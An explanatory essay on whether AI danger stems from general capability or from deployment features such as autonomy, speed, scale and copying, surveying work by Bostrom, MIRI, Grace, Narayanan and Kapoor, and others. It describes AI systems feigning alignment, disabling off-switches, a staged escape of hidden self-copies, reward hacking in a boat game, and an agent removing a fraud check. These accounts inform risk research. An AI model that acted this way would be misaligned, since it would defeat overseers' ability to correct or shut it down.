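# Does AI danger come from intelligence, or from autonomy, speed, scale and copying?

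## What the question asks

Researchers who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about where the danger comes from. On the capability view, it comes mainly from general capability, because a system that can out-think people at most kinds of task is dangerous more or less however its owners run it. The deployment view holds that the danger comes mainly from how people run AI systems, and that even a modest system can do great damage if it runs unattended, fast, in large numbers and with access to things that matter. Other positions fall in between, including the claim that only the combination of high capability and this kind of deployment is dangerous.

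Suppose a company has a model (a trained AI program) that writes software about as well as a competent professional. The company could put the model in a chat window, where a programmer asks questions and decides what to do with the answers. It could also turn the model into an agent, which uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, and have the programmer approve each step. Or it could start several thousand agents, connect them to the internet and let them work overnight unsupervised. If the company then got a much stronger model, better than human experts in most fields, it could use that model only in the chat window.

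| Arrangement | Model | Who decides on actions | Access | Pace | Running copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Coding model | The programmer | Text only | The programmer's | One |
| Step-by-step approval | Coding model | The agent proposes, the programmer approves | Files on one computer | The programmer's | One |
| Unattended agents | Coding model | The agents | Files and the internet | The machine's | Thousands |
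| Stronger model in the chat window | Much stronger model | The programmer | Text only | The programmer's | One |

Someone who holds the deployment view would say the unattended agents add the most danger. The model is the same one that was harmless in the chat window, but a mistake that the programmer would have caught can now reach thousands of machines before anyone looks. Someone who holds the capability view would say the stronger model adds the most danger. Even in a chat window, the person using it may carry out a plan that they could not have devised and cannot check, and a capable enough system may find ways to act outside the window.

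The example cannot settle the question as it stands. The move to unattended agents changes autonomy, speed, scale and copying at once, so the example does not show which of them causes the danger. The word "danger" is also vague, since it covers both a deleted database and the end of human control.

### Capability, propensity and the deployment properties

Capability is what a model can do at full effort with the tools it needs. It is general when it extends across many kinds of task. Some writers count the tools as part of capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. Under that definition, connecting the coding model to the internet makes it more capable, so any danger the connection adds counts as danger from capability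 by definition. The narrower definition keeps the tools separate from the model, which leaves open whether the danger comes from capability.

Propensity is how often a model does a harmful thing it is able to do. A coding model that could delete a customer's database and never does so is a different risk from one that does it once in a thousand runs, although a test of ability would score them the same. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the word more widely, for any systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, and give the difference from capability a mathematical form. For capability they take a standard formula from psychological testing:

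P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. With a tendency, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a system that likes red and must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger liking would cause the same mistake. The system can compare the sums in both cases.

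Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then pushed six families of language models to show more or less of four such tendencies, including risk aversion and readiness to answer without knowing. Propensity and capability together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone. The tendencies were mild, and the researchers measured them with deliberately easy multiple-choice questions. The experiment is good evidence that propensity and capability are distinct, but it doesn't show how often a model would sabotage its owner.

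The remaining terms describe how people run a system. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person deciding or approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows that developers can set it separately from everything else. The paper imagines an agent with the same model, tools and computer throughout, which is asked each time to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent offers search terms and summaries when asked. As a consultant, the user comments while the agent does the planning and most of the work. At the highest level of autonomy, the user only observes.

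Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission* that companies treat employees in much the same way, since a person may be able to do a job and still need approval first. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, rate an agent's technical ability on a five-level scale and then decide separately how much freedom it gets. Ability sets the upper limit on that freedom, so an agent that can only advise should not run a workflow. An agent can also be given less freedom than its ability allows, so even one that could run a whole plant may have to ask before every action.

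That ceiling is a rule for careful organisations, and nothing forces a careless one to follow it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish how much freedom a system has from how reliably it uses that freedom, and note that a system may have broad permissions but do badly at long tasks. This is the case that worries people on the deployment side. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the criteria and tests that researchers apply to agents, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of how much freedom anybody has given the system.

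Access means the tools, accounts, networks and permissions a system has, and it can vary independently of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. Another agent might have access to all of a company's systems but have to ask before using any of them. The importance of the systems an AI system deals with, such as power grids, financial systems or cloud computing, also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as a separate factor called "criticality".

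Speed is how fast a system acts compared with how fast people can notice a problem and stop it. The company could slow its unattended agents to one action an hour without changing anything else about them, and a log of a night's work would then fit on one page that someone could read in the morning.

Scale is how many instances (running copies of a model) are at work, or how many people and decisions they affect. At large scale, a fault that is rare in any one run can happen often. If the coding model deletes a database once in a thousand runs, a single agent running once a day will delete one about every three years, while five thousand such agents will delete about five a day.

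Ease of copying differs from scale. It is how little effort and money someone needs to add another instance. A firm may run one copy of a model that anyone with the right hardware could run a million times. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that starting another copy doesn't require repeating the model's training, whereas every new human expert needs an education. They caution that each copy still needs computing power, energy and permissions, so the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can achieve. They also caution that copies of one model share its weaknesses, so their errors may all occur at once. Researchers use the term "self-replication" for a system setting up further copies of itself without human help. This requires ability and access as well as a model that is easy to copy.

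### Cause, requirement and remedy

People who argue about the source of AI danger are often answering different questions, such as what causes the harm, what the harm could not happen without, or where it is easiest to intervene.

Injury researchers have long had to distinguish what caused an injury, what else had to be present for it to happen, and what could most easily have prevented it. William Haddon's matrix, which *A life course approach to injury prevention* applies to car crashes, sorts factors by whether they involve the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings, and by whether they act before, during or after the crash. Speeding acts before the crash, and seat belts act during it. If a speeding driver hits a tree and is hurt, the speeding caused the injury. The injury also couldn't have happened without a working engine, though nobody would blame the engine. A seat belt may have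 been the easiest way to prevent the injury, even though it does nothing about speeding.

There is a fairly standard answer to what AI systems would need in order to escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that would allow it: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the systems access and opportunity. Each side can find its own factor on that list, so the list does not decide between them. It also does not apply to every threat model (a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would come about). Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a malicious user can get dangerous help from a system with very little autonomy, and that one brief action can have lasting consequences.

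Calling a factor the main cause of AI danger means claiming that differences in that factor account for most of the difference between a safe outcome and a disaster. Which factor qualifies depends on what one takes as given. If companies will give whatever models they have broad access, then access hardly varies, and the outcome depends mainly on how capable the models are. If very capable models will soon be everywhere, then capability varies little, and it matters more who leaves the models running unattended and what they are connected to. Much of the disagreement about causes probably comes from different expectations about which of these futures is more likely.

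The question of where to intervene can have a different answer from both. A person may believe that the danger comes from capability and still put all their effort into deployment, because an organisation can change permissions this week. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, come close to this position. They expect models to keep improving, and they think it very likely that society will at some point face a threat of losing control of them. But they judge that too little is known about the role of capabilities and propensities, which they call intrinsic factors, to base a policy on them. They focus instead on extrinsic factors: where an organisation uses a system, what resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. They advise granting the minimum a task requires. They hold the capability view only in part, since they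 think a society becomes vulnerable only once advanced systems also have, or can get, enough access. They also warn that future systems might persuade users to grant more access, and in that respect their remedy depends on how capable the systems become.

The opposite combination is just as coherent. Someone may think the harm comes from millions of careless deployments, see no hope of policing them all, and so ask for limits on the few companies that build the models.

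This makes it risky to infer people's beliefs from their policies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that technical and policy discussions focus more on extrinsic governance measures than on the capabilities that might lead to a loss of control. This could be because most people hold the deployment view, or because they hold the capability view but find deployment easier to regulate. Rules can also cover both capabilities and deployment. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to consider a model's propensities and affordances (a term that overlaps with access) as well as its capabilities.

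### How severe, and for how long

Two people can also give opposite answers to the coding example because they have different harms in mind. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat a risk's severity separately from its cause. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by how many people it hurts and how badly, and by how hard it is to stop. Their scale runs from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control, which they can contain at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. Others use "loss of control" only for the upper part of that range. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*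 (2026), for instance, uses it only when there is no clear path to regaining control.

Sienicki and Sienicki draw the distinctions most carefully. They set recoverable disruption apart from three permanent outcomes: a collapse of civilisation that nobody can reverse, a lasting loss of human influence over the future, and extinction. Evidence for one is not evidence for another. A financial collapse need not destroy civilisation, and a destroyed civilisation may leave survivors who rebuild. They express the structure as a sum:

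P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is any of the permanent outcomes, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome after that catastrophe. The equation's last term covers permanent losses that occur without such a catastrophe. The equation follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Sienicki and Sienicki's paper is conceptual and estimates no probabilities, so it can show which claims need an argument but not which outcomes are likely.

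Recoverable damage and civilisation-scale catastrophe may well have different sources. A model needs little ability to cause recoverable damage. Thousands of unattended coding agents with a shared fault could wipe records at many firms, and the firms with backups would restore them. A catastrophe of that larger scale requires more, because the damage has to spread through things people depend on faster than they can stop it. Access to critical systems matters for that, and the ability to find weak points might too.

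Permanence is the hardest part to explain. People live all over the world and adapt, so something would have to keep defeating their efforts to recover. The explanation that best fits the capability view is a system that plans against people and is better at planning than they are. But Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower route, in which institutions hand decisions over to AI one after another, each time for sensible reasons, until nobody has the skills or alternatives to take them back. No step on that route requires a highly intelligent machine. But they do not claim that today's systems, or moderately capable ones, could bring about a permanent outcome. They argue that anyone who does claim this has to show why the remaining safeguards and the chances of recovery would all fail.

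## The case that danger comes from general capability

If an AI system could out-plan people, they might never recover from a catastrophe. Most of the argument that such a system would be dangerous is older than today's language models. It starts with what intelligence is, moves to what a highly intelligent system would try to do, and ends with who would win if its aims conflicted with people's. A reader can accept the early steps and still reject the conclusion.

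### Why ability does not bring good aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define it similarly in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe it as a combination of prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about a particular outcome. The stock market is good at predicting short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish is good at steering a game towards checkmate, but neither can do much else. The argument concerns systems that would do both well in nearly every field, and it applies whether or not they would be conscious.

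Prediction is easier to train than good steering, because reality provides the right answers. Suppose an AI system believes there is an 80 percent chance of rain. If its training rewards it in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever then happened, it does best by exaggerating. A forecast of 100 percent earns 0.8 on average, while the honest forecast earns only 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Developers avoid this by using the logarithm of the probability:

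S(q) = 0.8 · ln q + 0.2 · ln(1 − q)

Here q is the chance of rain that the system reports, and S is its average score. The score is highest when q is 0.8, so the system does best by reporting honestly, and more training tends to push any two systems towards the same accurate forecasts. Nobody has a comparable formula for scoring whether a system is pursuing good goals. Two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may agree about what will happen and still want opposite outcomes.

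Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant system could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. He allows for some exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, so anyone who argues from it that AI is dangerous must also show that the systems companies build are likely to have bad aims.

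The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, tries to show this in *The Problem*. It argues that developers grow AI systems by adjusting them until their behaviour scores well, and can't look inside to see what aims the systems have ended up with. It compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was once a good guide to nutrition but is a poor one now that they can buy junk food. An AI system might likewise learn to pursue something that went along with good behaviour during training, and keep pursuing it later when it no longer leads to good behaviour.

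Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that the gap would be so wide. She notes that AI systems trained on photographs produce convincing human faces and rarely leave out the nose. If they learn human values equally well, their mistakes may be no bigger than ordinary differences between people's values. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its developers' aims until it is free to act on its own. Such a system's real aims could be almost anything. MIRI expects this pretence because behaving well until there is a chance to seize power is an obvious strategy. Much of the disagreement about aims is about how likely training is to produce systems that pretend.

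### Why different aims lead to the same steps

We may be able to predict some of what a system will do even if nobody can tell what its final goal will be. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such systems to drivers, who have different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. Bostrom identifies five things that would help with nearly any goal: staying in operation, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. The idea that very different goals lead to these same intermediate ones is called instrumental convergence.

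*You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* summarises a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine whose only job is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off. If it is intelligent enough to work this out, it has a reason to disable the switch, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike the person who wants to switch it off.

Modest goals do not necessarily remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them in case it had made a mistake, and then build better equipment to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the system and it has no other goal to pursue, it never has a reason to stop.

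Bostrom attaches conditions to this argument. The system has to care about outcomes some way into the future. It also needs an easy way of getting resources, or the effort may not be worthwhile. He predicts unlimited expansion for a system with no serious rivals, and says that competition between systems of similar power would complicate matters in ways that researchers don't yet understand. So in his argument, how far a system has reason to go depends on its circumstances as well as its intelligence.

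Grace questions whether useful systems would pursue goals in this relentless way. Someone who wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend the time raising money for a better chess coach. A system might run a shop well by following learned patterns of behaviour, without looking for new and strange ways to increase profits. She suspects that businesses would prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

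MIRI answers that following patterns works only while the world stays predictable. A project that takes months will run into obstacles nobody foresaw, and a system that can finish it has to keep finding ways round them. On this view, persistence is part of being good at long tasks, and a system that treats a missing part as an obstacle may treat a person's interference as one too. The point about long tasks seems right, and companies are working hard to build agents that can do them. It is less clear that persistence at one task turns into a drive to control everything that might affect it. A system could work persistently to finish a piece of software without trying to influence what happens after that.

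### Who would win

MIRI expects AI systems to go well past human ability. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. Developers can also give a system ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the human birth canal limits the size of a baby's brain. But Go is a favourable example for this argument, since chess programs took decades to get from weak play to beating the world champion. If general ability rose that slowly, people would have years to study systems near their own level and use them to prepare for stronger ones.

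Russell thinks a system much more capable than people would beat them the way chess programs already do. MIRI quotes him asking his audience to imagine the world as a larger chessboard, on which machines see further ahead and make better moves. The comparison is limited because chess players can see the whole board, while much of the world is hidden or random. Grace points out that some tasks leave little room to do better than people, and that in others, such as forecasting the weather, more intelligence soon stops helping. MIRI thinks the world's extra complexity favours the machine, because it gives the machine more ways to attack and people more to defend.

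MIRI also expects superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than humans at everything, to be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than normal. They would do almost two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but says they could plan each one so carefully that they would need far fewer.

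This picture depends heavily on speed and scale, which are deployment properties. One brilliant scientist thinking at a normal pace would be much less of a threat than a nation of fast ones. MIRI calls the picture a minimum because it also expects the thinking to be better. Grace adds that the people opposing this nation would have powerful AI tools of their own. How much those tools would help depends on whether people could trust them and how far the tools lagged behind the strongest system.

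### Why limits would give way

This argument depends on the system being able to get around the limits people set. Suppose the company with the coding model buys a far stronger one and keeps it in the chat window. Someone who holds the deployment view would say that the company has then dealt with most of the danger, because it decides how much autonomy and access the model gets and how many copies run. Someone who holds the capability view would reply that the company decides these things only while the model can't change them. A capable enough system would get itself more access, which it could use to run more copies and act without approval.

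In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin by pointing out that companies don't try very hard to contain their models. Companies train them on internet-connected computers, let them run code, and link them to people's email and calendars, because a model that can do more makes more money. This is a good reason to doubt that tight limits will last. But companies treat weak models this way as much as strong ones, so it supports the deployment view at least as well as the capability view.

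They next argue that a sufficiently capable model could affect the world even if the company isolated it and let it talk to only one person, whom they call Alice. The company wants the model to invent things that no human could, so Alice has to carry out instructions that she doesn't fully understand, and the model can affect the world through her. The company could prevent this by having Alice follow only instructions that she could have come up with herself, but then it would have little use for such a powerful model. This is less of a problem with a weaker model, because experts can check its work.

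A system might also gain access that nobody meant to give it, by persuading people or by breaking into computers. Yudkowsky once played an AI in a private chat and won a bet that he could persuade the person playing its guard to let him out. This is weak evidence about a real machine and a trained guard, because it shows only that one person could persuade another when little was at stake. Viktoriya Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, was more concerned about hacking. She warned that a general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers and become very hard to shut down. She noted that ordinary computer viruses already cause this problem, which also means that spreading this way takes very little intelligence.

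Yudkowsky and Soares put these possibilities into a sequence. The system first avoids doing anything that would worry its owners. It gets a copy of itself running somewhere they can't see, so that switching off the original no longer stops it. It then places more copies in unlikely locations and hires people for small, innocent-looking jobs, none of whom know about the others. Eventually it has its own power and factories and no longer needs people. The early steps matter most for the argument because, once the system has taken them, its owners can no longer withdraw its permissions.

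The capability view holds that the more capable a system is, the less access it needs at the start to get the rest for itself. People won't reduce that starting access to zero, because a system with no access is useless. Above some level of capability, the access they give is therefore enough for the system to get the rest, and the limits they set no longer hold.

The claim could be wrong in two ways. A*(c) might stop falling, because intelligence can't overcome some barriers. For example, a system can't send data over a cable that doesn't exist, however well it plans. Or companies might reduce A for their strongest models faster than A*(c) falls, and accept that those models would be less useful. The Alice example suggests that a very low A would deprive a company of most of what it wanted from the model. It leaves open the most important question, which is how capable a system would have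 to be before A*(c) fell below the access that companies normally give.

There is more direct evidence about what would happen after an escape. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies could turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many computers and can't be shut off at a single point. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. In *Import AI 436* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a paper by the research organisation RAND on how to fight a hostile AI that had already spread. The options included destroying the internet, using other AI systems against it, and exploding nuclear weapons in space to knock out electronics on the ground. All of them might fail, and they would do enormous damage. Clark concludes that humanity should currently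 expect to lose such a fight. This evidence makes escape look very serious, but it doesn't show how likely escape is.

### Expert help without autonomy

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a malicious user can get dangerous help from a system with very little autonomy. This also supports the capability view, even if the model never escapes and isn't misaligned, because a model that only answers questions could give expertise to someone who wants to cause mass harm but doesn't know how.

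Small increases in such a person's chance of success could matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose a thousand people would attempt an attack, each with a one in a hundred thousand chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 0.01. If a model raised each person's chance to one in a thousand, the expected number would be 1, even though almost all attempts would still fail.

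This concern has become most concrete in software security. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires reading code and reasoning about it. Once a model has described a flaw, a criminal can exploit it or the program's maintainers can repair it. In 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model revealed very real risks to cybersecurity, including possible disruption of banking and critical infrastructure.

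Amodei is well placed to know what the model can do, though he also runs the company that sells it and is arguing for new laws. His essay doesn't separate what the model could do by answering questions from what it could do as an agent with tools, so the case is stronger evidence that capability matters than that autonomy doesn't matter. In response, Anthropic kept the model but limited its deployment by restricting who could use it.

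Amodei is more tentative about biology, where he says serious risks may soon follow. He thinks they could be harder to manage than the cyber risks, because attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders and an attack could do far more damage. The natural way to test this is an uplift study, in which researchers give two similar groups the same task, let only one use the model, and measure the difference in their results, called the uplift. Amodei cites no such study, so his claim about biology is a forecast. If a model helped people write better plans but didn't improve their laboratory skills, a study that scored only the plans would exaggerate the danger.

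### The threats this view puts first

The threat most closely tied to the capability view is a takeover, in which a misaligned system gains lasting control over people or kills them. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare objects that this depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give AI good aims, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system appears. The objection is fair, because an estimate above 90 percent requires confident answers to all three, and the arguments about pretence and about A*(c) don't justify that much confidence.

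AI could also speed up its own development. If AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI, each generation may arrive sooner than the last. People who hold the capability view worry about this because it would shorten the time between systems that people can check and systems that they can't. MIRI gives this feedback loop a large role. Krakovna thought the loop fairly likely, but expected general AI to threaten humanity's survival even if the loop were impossible.

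The last threat is expert help to attackers. Amodei proposes mandatory testing that would cover all of these threats. An outside organisation would test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks, and the government could block the release of any model that was too dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds the threat that people who control a fully obedient AI could use it to take power for themselves.

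### Human power and human culture

People who argue for the capability view often say that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent machine would dominate humans. Grace thinks this gets the history wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in modern America. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from the other side of the world. Bob is better off because millions of people made discoveries and passed them on, and because he lives among people who can trade and coordinate.

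If she is right, a machine somewhat more intelligent than any one person would still be far weaker than humanity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine would also need money, legal rights and people willing to deal with it, all of which society could refuse to provide. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), Glen Weyl similarly describes governments, religions and companies as already superintelligent, because they let large groups achieve things that no individual could.

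Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, that an AI system could have the equivalent of a civilisation almost immediately, because a company can copy a trained model onto every suitable computer it has. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after its release. AI systems could also use the factories and laboratories that humans have already built.

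Grace accepts much of this. She expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down, and probably better at coordinating. Her objection is therefore strongest against a single system slightly above human level, which is much weaker than the one MIRI has in mind. It also doesn't apply to every kind of work. If nobody can solve a mathematical problem, adding people of the same ability may not help, and the first machine to solve it has overtaken all of humanity at once.

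The reply to the point about numbers and culture is that AI would have numbers too, and could use human institutions. This weakens the capability view, because both advantages depend on easy copying and on access. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they don't put much weight on the comparison, because they expect one superintelligent system to be unlike any number of people. For systems closer to human level, though, their case is hard to make without the deployment properties.

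### Capability without a bad aim or a bad user

Capability can't be sufficient for catastrophe, because a very capable system would harm no one if it had good aims and nobody misused it. Grace's doubts about misaligned goals lead towards this objection, which is plainly correct but limited.

Researchers at MIRI expect many AI systems to have somewhat wrong aims, and they argue that capability determines how much harm results. They say a system that resists interference is only a nuisance while it is less intelligent than people, but becomes an enormous problem once it is more intelligent. They also argue that people can't safely test how a system would act if it could take over. A system that can't take over may behave well because it has no alternative, and nobody can observe how it behaves with a real opportunity until it has one.

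How far this answers the objection depends on how common bad aims turn out to be. If almost every highly capable system has bad aims, capability decides the outcome and can reasonably be called the main source of danger. If developers learn to give some systems good aims but fail with others, two equally capable systems could lead to opposite outcomes, and propensity would explain more of the difference. Misuse is harder to attribute to a model's propensity, because the aims that matter belong to people, and once enough people can use a capable model, some will want to do harm with it. A model that reliably refused to help them would reduce the danger, but only while nobody could remove the refusals or obtain an equally capable model without them.

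## The case that danger comes from how systems are run

A capable model can't hurt anyone until somebody runs it and decides what it can reach, how fast it acts and who checks its work. Some people who hold the deployment view find this reassuring because organisations have long experience of controlling how they use machines, but others think organisations are giving up that control.

### Capability and power

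The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the reassuring version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained tools that people controlled.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for focusing on power rather than intelligence, because AI's effects depend on power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and say people get most of theirs from tools and institutions. Grace makes a similar point by comparing a Stone Age genius with an ordinary American, but Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is itself one of these tools. They think a fair comparison would be between an AI system and people who also have AI systems, and they see no useful sense in which AI is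 more intelligent than people working with its help.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that this is true only because the comparison counts any improvement in AI as an improvement in people. Teams of a person and a computer used to beat the best chess computers, but by about 2013 the person had nothing left to add. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where fast calculation decides the game, but think few important tasks resemble it. Their comparison also assumes that people's AI tools will keep doing what they want, which is in doubt if systems are misaligned. The distinction between capability and power holds either way, because a mediocre program that places a hospital's orders can change much more than a brilliant model with no accounts, money or network connection.

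A new capability also takes several steps to have an effect. Narayanan, in slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, describes four stages. Researchers develop a language model, a company builds a product such as a code editor around it, individuals start using the product, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Something slows each stage down. For example, a model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Organisations may also have to change how they work, as factories did before they got much out of electricity.

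In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so there are many points at which someone can act before harm occurs. They add that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. This contradicts the central claim of the capability view, that a capable enough system would gain whatever access people withheld. Which side is right probably depends on the limit. A law requiring human trials of a new drug stays in force however clever the model becomes, but the model might get past other external limits by obtaining a password or persuading a manager.

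Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that people won't let a system make consequential decisions until long after it has proved reliable in less important work. They cite a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They found that most programs that make important predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime, still use decades-old statistical methods.

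AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study which found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their hospitals. It also describes how the social media site X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company soon restored the chatbot, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The guide answers that much of doctors' use is mundane, such as transcribing notes, and that in 2024 only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

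The two surveys measured different things, so they can't settle how fast medicine is adopting AI. The Grok episode is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain, because a large company skipped the testing they rely on. But it fits the deployment view well, because the chatbot did its damage through the huge audience its owner had connected it to and didn't need to be especially intelligent. If AI Futures Project is right about careless adoption, that weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism more than their explanation of where harm comes from.

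Misuse is a bigger problem for this explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter in May 2026 that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. They say the risk from attackers depends instead on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society has prepared.

### Four features of agency

Three years before that, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, had asked what makes some systems harder to control than others. They answered with four features, which add up to what they call agency:

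- **Underspecification** is how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact** is how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness** is how far it behaves as if someone had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

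Suppose a shop tells its coding agent to make the checkout page load faster. It doesn't say how (underspecification), and the agent's changes go live without review (directness of impact). The agent judges its work by loading time alone (goal-directedness) and makes a series of changes over a week, each building on the last (long-term planning). On the fourth day it removes a fraud check that slows the page. If any of these four conditions had been missing, the shop would have had a better chance of preventing this. It could have listed the permitted changes, reviewed each change before it went live, judged the work by more than loading time, or asked for one change at a time.

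Chan and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It left the course and kept driving in circles, because that earned more points than finishing the race. The same behaviour in finance or health care could do serious damage.

They separate agency from autonomy, and say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. A factory robot may work for months without an operator, but it makes the same product in the same way and affects little else. This distinction usefully corrects the idea that unattended machines are dangerous in themselves.

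The four features also complicate the deployment view, because only directness of impact is purely a matter of how people run a system. Carrying out a vague instruction or a long plan also requires a capable system. Chan and colleagues accept that agency may emerge from general improvements in capability even when developers didn't set out to build it. Operators can still refuse to give a model vague goals and long tasks, but they only face that choice once a model is fairly capable, because a weak model would fail at them.

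### Handing over control by degrees

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk to people rises with each degree of control they hand over. The researchers, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, divide agents into five levels:

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
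| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" assesses how greater autonomy would affect fourteen values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, using statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. Some benefits grow with autonomy, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more, but many of the risks grow too. An agent that can pay bills from a bank account can also empty it, and a stranger who hijacks an agent can use everything it is connected to.

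They argue against the top level because developers can block less of what an agent does there. At the first four levels, developers control which code an agent can run, so they can, for instance, prevent it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, an agent writes and runs its own code, which may open a way out that nobody foresaw. The authors found no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset this risk.

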